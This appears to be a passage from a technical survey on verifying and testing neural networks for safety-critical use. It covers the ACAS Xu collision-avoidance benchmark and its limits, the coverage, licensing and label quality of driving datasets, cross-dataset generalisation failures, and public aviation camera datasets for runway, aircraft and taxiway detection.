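Having only five inputs also makes verification easier, because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons, and halving all five ranges produces just 32 smaller boxes to check. Because each input is a physical quantity, an engineer can write a condition such as "the intruder is straight ahead" as an inequality. The task comes from a real aviation programme, which made it a more convincing example for safety research than handwritten digits.

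By 2026 ACAS Xu had become too easy to separate the leading tools. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier entered as a baseline, settled 92 of the 186 instances. Its developer argues that a benchmark is of little use for measuring progress once such a simple tool can solve almost all of it. Researchers have started to build harder versions. One program rewrites existing networks, including those for ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify.

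### How much the properties cover

A proof applies only to the inputs that meet the property's condition. Property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of the space formed by the five input ranges, and property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Property 4 fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly zero, so it covers no volume. These fractions show how much of a network's behaviour could go unchecked even if it satisfied all ten properties. They are not probabilities, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the space.

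The properties are also weaker safety requirements than they might appear. Under property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by three degrees per second. Even if it began instantly, it would move an aircraft flying at 980 feet per second only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, the correct advice comes far too late. Property 3 is therefore a useful check that the network hasn't learned something absurd, but a network could satisfy it and still fail to prevent collisions.

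A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how likely a violation is. A network that violates property 2 on one input in a billion gets the same result as one that violates it on half of them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability, with ACAS Xu as one of its test cases. The method divides the inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to show that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes contain 99.2% of the probability and the unsafe ones 0.3%, the probability of a safe answer must lie between 99.2% and 99.7%. The method then divides the undecided boxes further until the range is narrow enough.

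This result is closer to what a safety assessment needs, but it depends on knowing how the inputs are distributed. Li and colleagues assume a normal distribution around a given value, which is a reasonable model of sensor noise but not of the encounters an aircraft will have over its lifetime. Engineers would need traffic data to model those encounters, and they would again have to show that the data is representative.

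### Encounters instead of single decisions

During an encounter, ACAS Xu updates its advisory about once a second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the distance and angles that the network receives next. The ten properties cover only one decision at a time, so they leave out this closed loop.

Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and flew ideal turns, and that the intruder flew in a straight line.

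Bak and Tran's method starts from collisions and works backwards in time. For each collision, it finds every situation one step earlier from which the network's advice would lead there, then repeats the process for those earlier situations. If no earlier situations remain, the collision can't happen in practice. To keep the number of network inputs finite, Bak and Tran rounded the inputs to a grid. When they couldn't prove safety, they made the grid finer and tried again. Eventually they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also allowed the aircraft to collide.

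This is strong evidence that proofs about single decisions are not enough. The search looked for any possible collision rather than sampling typical traffic, so it did not show how often such encounters occur. Estimating that frequency would require an encounter model built from radar records. The result applies to networks trained on an early prototype of the table, so it doesn't establish that the final ACAS Xu has the same fault.

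Closed-loop proofs can also succeed. Christensen and colleagues mention earlier work that proved collision-avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X. HCAS gives horizontal advice and VCAS gives vertical advice.

### Tables in the standard, and a network with a safety net

RTCA published DO-386, the standard for ACAS Xu, in December 2020. The standardised system uses lookup tables, not neural networks. The 45 benchmark networks are research models, so a proof about them doesn't certify a product that anyone flies. But the tables are useful to a developer who wants to replace them with a network, because they specify the right answer for every situation on the grid.

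Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), including engineers from Airbus, used this in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They combined a network with a "safety net", a small table of correct answers for the situations in which the network might be wrong. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't in the table.

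To build the safety net, they divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, with edges at the grid values of the original table. A fast approximate verifier checked whether the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table. If the result was inconclusive, they ran two exact verifiers, including Reluplex. Any box that still lacked a proof went into the safety net. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the network is always right, because a failed proof only makes the safety net larger.

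Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the table about 95% of the time and needed safety nets of only 162 and 39 kilobytes. But the proofs covered only aircraft already at the same altitude, with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. A safety net covering every speed and altitude difference would be much larger. The networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes, far more than those of Julian and colleagues.

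Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS without a verifier. They ran each network on every point of its grid and stored the points where it disagreed with the table.

| System | Share of points the networks get right | Size of the networks | Size of the safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit into the 512 megabytes of a current flight computer. The table contains every input on the grid, so the test data can't be an unrepresentative sample and the networks don't have to generalise to unseen inputs. It was therefore sensible to train and test the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake.

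The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest point, and HCAS has only 41 values for the intruder's direction, nine degrees apart on average. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, so the two systems may give different advice when a situation falls between points. Damour and colleagues' proofs cover whole boxes, including the space between grid points.

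The full ACAS Xu standard is also much larger than HCAS, which fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid covering the standard's full range would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. They present the sizes they report as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified product.

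Even a perfect match with the table would not prove that the aircraft avoids collisions, because the combined system would also reproduce any bad advice in the table. The designers need separate evidence that the table is safe and that the sensors measure the intruder's position and speed accurately enough.

### From five numbers to a camera image

The methods that work for ACAS Xu are much harder to apply to networks that process camera images. An engineer can define "straight ahead" as −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, but nobody has a formula for "runway" in pixel values, so there is no input condition to give a verifier. There is also no table of correct answers for all possible images.

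Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, describes ACAS Xu as the simplest situation for developing a certification strategy, because the network replaces a table whose answers are known to be right. The workgroup also studied a network that recognises railway signals in camera images, for which it worked on dataset requirements and statistical guarantees.

The usual substitute is a proof of local robustness, which covers only small changes to one labelled image. Splitting the input space into smaller boxes is also impractical, because halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image would produce 2^3,072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

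Network size is becoming less of an obstacle. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an ImageNet network. VGGNet-16 has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. However, the properties covered only small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Results were much worse on road signs, where no tool proved any of the 45 properties and the best tool found counterexamples to 36.

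Some researchers describe changes to an image in physical terms instead. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional maps of rooms to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 instances. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a landing aircraft moves more than that between any two frames.

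Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene. A verifier can treat the two networks as one network with four inputs, which makes the problem about as small as ACAS Xu. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 properties and finding one violation.

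Those proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. Two numbers are unlikely to capture every shadow, puddle and worn marking on a real taxiway, and the generator can't be expected to produce conditions missing from its training images. Engineers would have to compare the generated images with recordings from real taxiways before relying on such a proof.

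## Shared driving datasets

Engineers can choose from many recordings of real roads. A 2024 survey listed 265 driving datasets, according to *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026). None of them has become a common benchmark for driving, as ACAS Xu has for aviation.

The table combines figures from comparisons in *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) and *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026). It also includes figures that Waymo's engineers, in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and NVIDIA give for their own releases. A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. An end-to-end model is a single model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path.

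| Dataset | Amount | Places | Sensors | Labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6 hours, 15,000 labelled frames | Karlsruhe, Germany | Stereo camera, lidar | 3D boxes, 8 object types | Non-commercial |
| Cityscapes | 25,000 labelled frames | 50 cities in Germany and nearby countries | Stereo camera | A class for each pixel, roughly drawn in 20,000 frames | Non-commercial |
| BDD100K | 1,111 hours | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | One camera | 2D boxes, 10 types | Research and education |
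| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 5 radars, lidar | 3D boxes, 23 types | Non-commercial |
| Waymo Open | 11 hours | US cities, including San Francisco and Phoenix | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 3D boxes, 4 types | Non-commercial |
| Argoverse 2 | 4 to 6 hours | 6 US cities | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 3D boxes, 30 types | Non-commercial |
| Zenseact Open | 100,000 separate frames, 10 hours of video | 14 European countries | One camera, 3 lidars | 2D and 3D boxes, 156 types of road sign | Commercial use allowed |
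| Waymo end-to-end (2025) | 4,021 clips of up to 20 seconds | City names withheld | 8 cameras | The path driven, human ratings of other paths | Non-commercial |
| NVIDIA Physical AI (2025) | 1,727 hours | US and 24 EU countries | 7 cameras, lidar, radar in about half the clips | Machine-made only | Development with NVIDIA technology, for 12 months |

The number of frames is a poor guide to variety. *DrivIng* (2026) has more than 63,000 labelled frames, but they all come from one 18-kilometre route, driven once by day, once at dusk and once at night. Repeating the route helps isolate the effect of light but provides little information about other roads. The labelled frames in nuScenes cover about 5 square kilometres and those in Waymo Open cover 76, while Zenseact's separate frames cover 705. Zenseact covered this larger area by choosing single moments from two years of driving, so most of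 its camera images come without a video sequence.

The 40,000 labelled frames in nuScenes come from only 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long. By the zero-failure bound, a perfect result might therefore show only that a detector fails in fewer than 0.3% of scenes.

### Why driving has no single standard

The vehicles that recorded these datasets carried different sensors. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and nuScenes' has 32. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) counted about ten times as many lidar points per car in Waymo's data as in nuScenes. A company whose car has no lidar can't use a lidar benchmark. Trucks need sensors with a longer range because they take longer to stop, and the 3,828 highway sequences in *TruckDrive* (2026) come from long-range sensors on heavy vehicles.

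Labeling rules also differ between datasets. Waymo Open has one class for all vehicles, whereas nuScenes separates cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles. To compare datasets, *From Dataset to Real-world* (2025) had to split Waymo's vehicle class into five, using finer labels that exist for only part of the data.

Most licences forbid commercial use, which is a problem when the data is needed as evidence about a commercial product. Zenseact's dataset allows it under CC BY-SA 4.0, and Alibeigi and colleagues describe the dataset as the first large one to do so. According to NVIDIA's data card, its dataset can also be used commercially, but NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, a set of extra labels for the same recordings, describes the same agreement as a non-commercial research licence.

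NVIDIA's agreement would cause particular trouble in certification. It makes benchmarking results confidential, so a manufacturer would apparently need NVIDIA's permission to show them to an authority. It also expires after 12 months, when users must destroy their copies of the dataset. Cars stay on the road for 9 to 23 years, so an investigator who wanted to repeat a test after an accident might find that the manufacturer no longer had the data.

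Privacy law is a further difficulty because street recordings contain faces and number plates. To comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Zenseact released each of its 100,000 frames in two versions, one with these details blurred and one with artificial replacements. In initial experiments, neither version made trained models worse. Deletion is harder to reconcile with a fixed benchmark, because users of NVIDIA's dataset must delete data on request and two teams that run the same test a year apart may not have the same images.

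Fleet recordings are also valuable to the companies that own them. NATIX, which collects video from cars, supplied about 5,500 hours from 28 countries for the experiments in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026). At the time, the public could download 100 hours, and more than 2,000 were promised. Waymo has logs of millions of miles but released a few thousand short clips, without naming the cities.

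### What is scarce

Recordings of ordinary driving are no longer scarce. Alam and colleagues collected 36,204 hours of dashcam video from YouTube, covering 10,538 towns and cities in 238 countries and territories. In NVIDIA's dataset, the smallest national share, Bulgaria's, is about five hours, almost as much as all of nuScenes. Night and rain are common in the newer collections.

Crashes remain scarce in these datasets because they are rare per mile driven. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 36,204 hours of driving covers about 900,000 miles. At the US rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about two reported crashes and 0.01 deaths over that distance. Videos that people choose to share contain far more crashes than normal driving does, so Alam and colleagues removed crashes and their aftermath to keep the collection closer to routine traffic. Police databases describe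 crashes in detail, but as coded records without the images a detector would need.

To find rare events, Xu and colleagues sorted driving logs into 11 categories, such as roadworks, cyclists and debris, and wrote rules to pick out difficult situations. In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

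The rules rely on labels that Waymo's own software produced. If that software missed an object entirely, the search could easily miss it too, and those are the cases a safety assessor would most like to see. To turn results on these clips into a failure rate for normal driving, an assessor would also need to know how often each kind of event occurs.

Driving datasets cover severe weather unevenly. Cityscapes has no bad weather, and all of KITTI was recorded on clear days. CADC, a Canadian dataset, concentrates on winter driving but has only about 7,000 labelled frames, all from one region. Kroth and colleagues found that datasets rarely record the exact weather, so an engineer who wants to know how hard it was raining must look up the place and time in a weather archive, which may be wrong for that street.

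Driving datasets now cover more countries, but the quality of the data from this wider range has improved less. Of the 191 datasets whose origin the 2024 survey analysed, 48 came from Europe, half of them from Germany, and 40 from the United States. NVIDIA's data comes only from the United States and the European Union. The YouTube collection covers a much wider range of countries, but it has no lidar, no camera calibration and no object labels made by people. Coverage of vehicle types is also uneven. Kroth and colleagues could not find a large public dataset recorded from a city bus.

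None of the datasets in the table began with a full operational design domain (ODD) for a particular product. Kroth and colleagues propose starting with the ODD. Engineers would first list the situations a vehicle must handle, such as a truck turning in a narrow street with tram tracks. They would break each situation down into road layout, roadside structures, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and digital information. They would then compare this list with existing recordings and record new drives only for what is missing. Cobblestones and low bridges are easy to find on public maps. Roadworks are harder to find because datasets seldom label them and no comparable map shows where future ones will be.

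### Train in Germany, test in the USA

If one dataset represented driving in general, a detector trained on it should also work on other driving datasets. Wang and colleagues tested this with lidar data from KITTI, Waymo Open, nuScenes, the first Argoverse dataset and a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They converted all five to one format, trained a separate copy of the same detector on each, and ran every copy on every dataset.

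The detector draws a 3D box around each car. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total volume they cover, is at least 0.7. Average precision combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that are correct. The table gives the results for fully visible cars within 30 metres, the easiest setting.

| Trained on | Average precision on KITTI | Average precision on Waymo |
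|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 85.3 |

Despite these poor figures, the detectors found most of the cars. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap below 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there. Their boxes were in roughly the right place but were the wrong size, because cars in the American data are larger. A box with the correct centre that is 15% too big in each dimension has an overlap of only 0.66, which is low enough to count as a failure.

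Replacing the predicted car sizes with the true ones raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo's data from 11.9 to 77.1. This helps diagnose the problem but can't fix it in practice, because a real car doesn't know the true sizes. The researchers therefore resized the cars in the German training data to match the American average and trained the detector further, which brought the score to 53.3. Further training on ten labelled American scenes brought it to 70.9.

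The safety risk is serious, though smaller than one might infer from the 11.9 figure. Slightly overestimating a car's size may cause unnecessary braking, while underestimating a pickup truck's length by a metre could lead to a collision in a tight manoeuvre. The developers could not have predicted either error from the German test scores.

### Newer transfer experiments

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, ran a similar experiment with camera images. They trained the same type of detector separately on Cityscapes, BDD100K and two collections of everyday photographs, and scored it only on object classes that each pair of datasets shared. The detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.298 on its own dataset and 0.275 on Cityscapes. The detector trained on Cityscapes scored 0.402 on its own dataset but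 0.025 on BDD100K. One passage of the paper swaps the two directions, but its results table is clear. A plausible reason for the difference is that BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, which Cityscapes lacks.

Different names for the same object explain little of this loss. When Chakraborty and colleagues also accepted labels with a similar meaning, the Cityscapes detector's score on BDD100K rose only from 0.025 to 0.040.

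A change in sensor position can be enough to make a model perform poorly. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) trained camera-only detectors on nuScenes, where the camera is 1.51 metres above the ground, and tested them on data from a robot with its camera at 0.75 metres. Performance was very low even with a method designed for changes of height. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports a severe loss of performance when a lidar detector trained on Argoverse 2 runs on nuScenes, and attributes it to the different lidars. The layout of traffic also matters. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) compares four datasets and finds that the positions of objects around the car differ markedly between them.

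Variety in the training data seems to help more than volume. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), researchers used the errors of a model trained to predict how traffic would develop to pick out complex situations in Argoverse 2. Training on 63,000 scenarios from varied places gave better results than training on 200,000 from one place. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) describes driving programs that, on at least some measures, did better on the nuPlan dataset after training on Waymo's data than after training on nuPlan itself. A company therefore can't assume that training only on local data will give the best local results, though it still needs local data for testing.

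### Tests on streets the model already knows

A test set can also be too close to the training data. NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark for end-to-end models, with recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, so most of the test set consists of different recordings of the same streets.

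They redivided the four cities so that training and test scenes came from separate areas, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each model once on the standard division and once on the new one, and compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the standard version had usually trained on other drives through the same places. The maximum score is 100, and a plan that leaves the road scores zero.

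| Model | Sensors | Score, standard training | Score, places unseen | Scenes with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7%, rising to 5.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras, lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4%, rising to 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1%, rising to 15.1% |
| Ego-MLP | None | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4%, rising to 30.1% |

Ego-MLP plans from the car's own past motion and can't recognise a street, so its small loss roughly indicates how much the change of training data matters by itself. For DiffusionDrive, the gap between versions was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The standard version also drew roads hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible ones. In one scene it repeated an error in the dataset's map, leaving out a piece of road that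 the cameras showed.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache reached a different conclusion earlier in 2026. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and DrivoR scored no worse on a test that included artificially redrawn scenes. When Poh and colleagues left out Pittsburgh and used only real recordings, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each scored about 11 points lower there. The two groups used different tests and mostly different models, so it is unclear whether redrawn images remove the benefit of memory or only hide it.

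Whether memorizing streets is a fault in a model depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. A taxi service that keeps to mapped streets may reasonably use what its model has memorized, as long as the model detects when roadworks change the layout, so its test set has to include streets that have changed. A manufacturer selling cars across a continent can't rely on memorized streets, so its test set has to consist of streets that are absent from the training data.

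Separating the places made a larger difference in nuScenes. For SparseDrive, another end-to-end model, the share of plans that led to a collision rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Some of that increase may come from harder scenes, because each version had its own test set. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), SparseDrive trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, where cars drive on the left. Letting the model adjust itself while driving reduced the rate in one district from 0.45% to 0.25%, but an assessor would then have to evaluate a model that keeps changing.

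### Missing and wrong labels

Labeling errors also make a dataset's scores less reliable. In 2020 Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow hand-checked 15,000 images in a driving dataset from the online school Udacity and found problems in about a third of them, including hundreds of unlabeled pedestrians. Daniel Kang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for suspicious labels, such as one that disappears for a few frames. In 2022 they reported that over 70% of the validation scenes in Lyft's dataset were missing at least one bounding box.

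KITTI has similar faults, even though researchers have used it since 2012. Sarina Penquitt and colleagues had several people check each doubtful pedestrian box and estimated in 2025 that at least 24% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. The best automatic methods for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them.

Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians, but the people who labelled it overlooked 100 who were small or partly hidden. A detector misses 9 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 30 of the other 100. Its measured miss rate is 1%, but its true miss rate is 3.9%. The 70 unlabelled pedestrians it does find also count as false alarms, so a detector that finds more of them could get a lower score.

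Errors may be harder to find when software makes the labels, because the labelling program and the detector can have the same weaknesses. NVIDIA states that the labels in its large release are automatic and not ground truth (verified correct answers). Its *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a subset of about 1,100 clips, has more accurate calibration, but software estimated its 3D boxes too. Such data are useful for training, but someone would have to check a sample by hand before using them to measure a detector's miss rate.

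Almost all labels in Waymo Open are within 80 metres of the car, while Zenseact's extend to 245 metres. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour needs about 80 metres to stop even on a dry road, not counting reaction time, so Waymo Open's labels can't be used to test whether a detector would spot an obstacle early enough on a motorway.

### Objects that no one trained for

Some researchers have built test sets of objects that ordinary datasets leave out. Fishyscapes, which Hermann Blum and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests whether a network can recognise that part of an image belongs to no known class. Some of its images are Cityscapes scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and others show real items lying on a road. The networks were good at dividing ordinary street scenes into road, cars and people, but their uncertainty estimates were poor at picking out the strange objects.

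SegmentMeIfYouCan (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. One part has 100 test images of unusual things anywhere in the scene, such as animals, and another shows obstacles on the road ahead. By 2024, the best methods had passed 90% average precision on both parts. Even a perfect result on 100 images would only support a claim that a method fails on fewer than 3% of similar images.

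CODA (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has 1,500 scenes, taken mostly from existing driving datasets, with more than 30 types of object, such as dogs, pushchairs and overturned barriers. No detector trained on the large driving datasets had an average recall above 12.8% on these objects. Recall is the share of objects found, averaged here over several thresholds for how much the predicted box must overlap the labelled one. Many of the objects had no label in the original datasets, so the usual scores did not count them as missed.

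The people who built these datasets sought out strange objects, so the results can reveal a weakness but don't show how often a system would fail in ordinary driving. Once a test is public, developers can also train on similar objects. If they train on dogs in the road, for example, a dog no longer tests how the system handles something unfamiliar.

### What MLPerf Automotive measures

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to an industry standard, a benchmark for the computers inside cars, developed with chip makers and other suppliers. It measures how quickly a computer runs five given models, not how well a car drives. Four of the models process road scenes, and the fifth is a language model for the dashboard.

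For the driving models, the result is the time within which the computer finishes 99.9% of its tasks. The benchmark uses this stricter measure instead of an average because an occasional long delay can be dangerous. At 15 frames per second, though, the computer can still exceed that time about once every 67 seconds, and the benchmark doesn't limit by how much.

Processing speed affects safety. On an older data-centre processor, the reference program for finding objects in eight-megapixel images took 592 milliseconds by this measure, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 16 metres. Manufacturers can use such figures to rule out hardware that is too slow, and some companies have begun to include the benchmark in their requests to suppliers.

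Accuracy is only a minimum requirement. A supplier may simplify a model to make it faster, but the simplified model must keep 99% or 99.9% of the original's accuracy, depending on the task. A computer can therefore pass while repeating the original model's mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian. Shojaei and colleagues plan to add measures for rare and difficult objects and for errors that cluster in time, which would be more relevant to a safety claim.

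The benchmark's developers also faced the licensing problem. No public dataset had the variety, sensors and labels they wanted, and suppliers might use the results in sales, which non-commercial licences may not allow. They obtained permission to use nuScenes and bought synthetic images from Cognata. The object detector took an average of 76 to 78 milliseconds on the synthetic images and 73 to 76 on real ones from Zenseact, using a faster processor. This is good evidence that the synthetic images are suitable for measuring speed, which depends mainly on image size, but not that a detector makes the same mistakes on both.

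### One benchmark or several

A single benchmark would make results easier to compare and give developers a common target, as ACAS Xu did for verification. Poh and colleagues tested four models and found that they ranked in the same order whether or not they had trained on the test streets. Even a flawed common test can therefore identify the better model.

The size of the differences between models was less reliable. On unseen places, DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. A buyer who paid more for a six-point advantage might not get it in new places. A single dataset would also favour one set of sensors and one set of traffic rules, and every developer would have a reason to tune its models to the streets in that dataset.

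*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) recommends designing each dataset around one gap in research. Its example is KITScenes, a pair of datasets. The first, introduced in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), combines data from accurate long-range sensors with detailed maps. The second contains rare situations and scores several acceptable manoeuvres, because there is often more than one safe way to avoid an obstacle. Merging the scores from the two datasets would make it harder to tell whether a model had misread the map or made a bad decision.

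This approach suits research, but it produces more datasets that are hard to combine. Wang and colleagues had to convert four of their five datasets before they could run any comparisons. Common file formats, object classes and scoring rules would remove much of that work without requiring everyone to use the same images.

For a safety claim, the case for several test sets is stronger. Researchers discovered the errors in car size and the dependence on familiar streets only when they changed the test location. Separate sets for different regions, vehicles and sensors would let an assessor choose those that match a product's ODD. An independent body could also keep the recordings secret. Xu and colleagues already do something similar on a small scale by withholding the last eight seconds of each test clip and including some cities only in the test set.

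## Shared aviation datasets

Public datasets for aircraft cameras cover three tasks: finding the runway during landing, spotting other aircraft, and steering along a taxiway. The largest landing datasets consist mostly or entirely of computer-generated images. Their value as safety evidence depends on whether a neural network that works on generated images also works on real ones.

### Public datasets by task

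LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is the closest match for the runway finder. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) introduced it because they knew of no open dataset of runways seen from the front of an aircraft. They produced most of the images with Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the ground from satellite pictures. A program labels these images by calculating where the runway's corners appear from a given camera position. The real images are frames from landing videos. People had to label these frames by hand, so the first version had only 103 of them. Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) later released a version with more than 1,800.

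LARD also has a stated operational design domain (ODD), which requires clear daylight and one fully visible runway with striped markings at its near end. The aircraft must be inside a cone that starts three nautical miles from the runway. Six values determine whether the aircraft is inside the cone: its distance, two angles that give its position, and its pitch, roll and yaw.

Stating an ODD doesn't guarantee that the images match it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a training set of 12,212 LARD images and found that only 64% were inside the cone. This may be partly because Ducoffe and colleagues had drawn each value at random around the middle of its range. If six independent values each stay within range 93% of the time, all six do so only about 65% of the time. Dario and colleagues removed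 the images outside the cone before training their own network. They couldn't check the weather in the same way, because LARD doesn't record it.

*BARS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents images of about 40 airports in different weather and light, made with the flight simulator X-Plane. The labels outline the runway, its threshold stripes and the marks that pilots aim for. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the Runway Landing Dataset as another set made mainly with X-Plane, covering whole landings in varied weather.

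NASA has released real video of landings at helipads rather than runways. *Visual and Inertial Datasets for an eVTOL Aircraft Approach and Landing Scenario* (Brown, Kawamura et al.) describes footage filmed from a drone and a helicopter at three sites in California and Florida, including a hospital roof. The helicopter flights, some at dawn, dusk or night, were all in weather clear enough to fly by sight. The approaches follow slopes of six and nine degrees, two to three times as steep as an airliner's, because NASA was studying future air taxis.

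Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset*, which is for spotting other aircraft, has 4,943 sequences of real flight video, each about two minutes long. Two aircraft with cameras flew planned encounters with each other, according to AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, the page of a 2021 contest based on the data. On average, objects in the dataset fill only 0.01% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels. All flights took place in good daylight, and only 5% of the sequences have poor visibility.

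The contest's scoring is closer to a safety requirement than average precision is. A program had to track the other aircraft for at least three seconds, normally before it came within 300 metres, and could raise no more than one false alarm every two hours. *Long Range Object-Level Monocular Depth Estimation for UAVs* (2023) reports errors in the distance labels for some objects less than ten metres away.

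*AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of simulated images showing three types of aircraft in six kinds of cloud cover and four regions. In about 63% of the images, the aircraft is within 500 metres of the camera. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 65 metres per second each would close that distance in less than four seconds, so many of the images show an aircraft that a detector should already have found.

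Smyers and colleagues also provide a closed-loop test, in which a simulated aircraft climbs or descends when the detector spots an intruder. They ran 8,640 encounters, each of which would have ended in a near collision if the aircraft had taken no action. On the test images, their detector did best with the Boeing 737, which is larger than the other two types. Yet the rate of near collisions with 737s was between the rates for the other two, so the image scores did not fully predict the results of the simulated encounters. The test is easier than real flight in one respect, because the simulator supplies the intruder's position once the detector has found it, whereas a real system would have to estimate that position.

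*TartanAviation* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings of real aircraft from fixed ground cameras at one airport near Pittsburgh. The recordings cover more than a year, but 56% of the images have no clouds and only 6% have rain or other precipitation. The dataset suits a system that watches an airport better than a detector on an aircraft, which would see a moving background and approach other aircraft from different angles.

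The public taxiing images for networks like TaxiNet are also simulated. *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) contains views from a camera on the wing, generated in X-Plane and labelled with the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. *Computer Vision Dataset for Aircraft Taxi Operations* (Horn and Brown) contains real video of 310 ground movements, 60 of them at night, recorded from two of NASA's research aircraft.

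### Why real landing images are scarce

The table compares the datasets by size, share of real images and whether they have a stated ODD.

| Dataset | Task | Contents | Real images | Stated ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD (2024 version) | Landing | About 19,000 images | About 10% | Yes |
| LARD 2.0 | Landing | About 110,000 images | None | Yes |
| BARS | Landing | 10,256 images | None | No |
| Runway Landing Dataset | Landing | Sequences of whole landings | Mostly simulated | No |
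| NASA helipad video | Landing | Approaches to three helipads | All | No |
| Airborne Object Tracking | Other aircraft | 5.9 million images from 164 hours | All | No |
| AVOIDDS | Other aircraft | 72,000 images | None | No |
| TartanAviation | Other aircraft | 3.1 million images in 550 sequences | All | No |
| NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset | Taxiing | Wing-camera images with positions | None | No |
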